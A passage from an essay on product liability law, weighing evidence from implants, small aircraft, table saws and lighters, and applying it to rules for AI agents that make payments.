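The evidence against liability is strongest for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, an American company, sold jaw implants containing Teflon, a plastic made by DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent many millions of dollars defending itself. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers at about the same time, and several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

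*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The chemical companies patented as many new plastics as before, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

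This is evidence against making a rich supplier pay for harm caused by a bankrupt customer's product when the supplier has little control over the design. It is weaker evidence about safety, because patents don't measure whether patients are safer, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been as dangerous as Vitek's. But patients also lost any safer implants that companies would otherwise have developed.

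### Small aircraft

In 1994 Congress freed the makers of small aircraft from most liability for planes more than 18 years old. Planes reached that age in different years, so economists could compare each plane before and after its manufacturer's liability ended, and with planes that hadn't reached the limit. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that ending liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

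The explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. They retired some old planes, flew less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. This fits Shavell's model, which predicts that victims who can prevent accidents take too little care when they expect full compensation.

The result is weak evidence about design because the planes were at least 18 years old when the liability ended, and their manufacturers had made the main design decisions long before. Manufacturers also remained liable for new planes. The study therefore supports reducing a victim's compensation when the victim was careless, but it doesn't show that liability fails to make new aircraft safer. It is most relevant to agents when the customer controls the risk, as the furniture maker does when it chooses which bank account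 to connect.

### Whether liability adds anything

Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability may do more harm than good for many widely sold products. Regulators already require companies to make such products safe, and customers avoid brands with a bad safety record. Victims often have insurance, so they don't depend on the manufacturer for compensation. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that every dollar that reaches a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

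In "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability", A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell looked for evidence that liability had made small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine safer, and found little. The accident rate of small aircraft, for example, kept falling after a 1994 US law limited manufacturers' liability. They don't reject liability for every product, and their argument against it is weaker where regulation is thin or where customers can't tell which products are dangerous.

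In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that regulators often lack money and information, that customers can't judge hidden dangers, and that the shortage of studies showing a benefit from liability doesn't prove there is none. They also value liability because it lets an injured person hold the responsible company to account, which the economic model leaves out.

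Table saws support parts of both arguments. The commission took more than 22 years to decide against a rule, the kind of regulatory weakness Goldberg and Zipursky describe. Reputation didn't make up for the missing rule, since manufacturers without the brake kept most of the market. But an eight-day trial and a $1.5 million award also did little to change the saws in the shops, so a court can compensate one victim without giving a whole industry enough reason to change its designs.

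Polinsky and Shavell doubt liability under conditions that are mostly missing for invoice agents. No specific safety rule covers the payments, and customers can't easily compare agents' records. Polinsky and Shavell's estimate of legal costs still matters. If compensating the furniture maker for its $40,000 loss cost another $40,000 in legal and administrative expenses, a check that prevented the loss would be much better value than a lawsuit.

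### From saws and lighters to agents

The cigarette lighter rule worked on a danger that manufacturers knew how to reduce cheaply. A list of approved bank accounts is similar, because any competent builder can add one without a patent license from a company like SawStop. The success with lighters therefore supports a rule about first payments to new accounts more than one requiring every agent to use a costlier system like CaMeL.

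Injuries from saws and lighters are also easy to see. A person who loses a finger goes to hospital, and the CPSC can estimate the national total from a sample of emergency departments. Fire departments record who started a fire, so researchers could compare fires started by younger and older children. Harm from agents can stay hidden, and without a comparable national count nobody could tell whether a new rule was working. Mandatory incident reports would allow the same kind of comparison if each recorded the type of agent, the action it took and its interlocks.

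Osorio knew who had made his saw, but someone harmed by an agent may not know whom to sue. Several suppliers left the market after the implant lawsuits, and a model developer that had to pay for harm caused by start-ups' agents might likewise stop supplying those start-ups. That seems less likely than it was for DuPont, because agents are an important source of income for model developers. But developers would be more likely to drop small customers that bring in little revenue and are expensive to check.

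The older rules were easier to write because the dangers changed slowly. CPSC could use the same 3.5-millimetre limit in 2017 and 2023 because fingers and blades had stayed the same, even though a new kind of brake had appeared in between. Apart from payments, few of the dangers from agents are as stable. Software is faster to change than saws, which take ten or twenty years to wear out and be replaced. A developer can add a payment check to every customer's agent in a single update, but can also remove it just as quickly.
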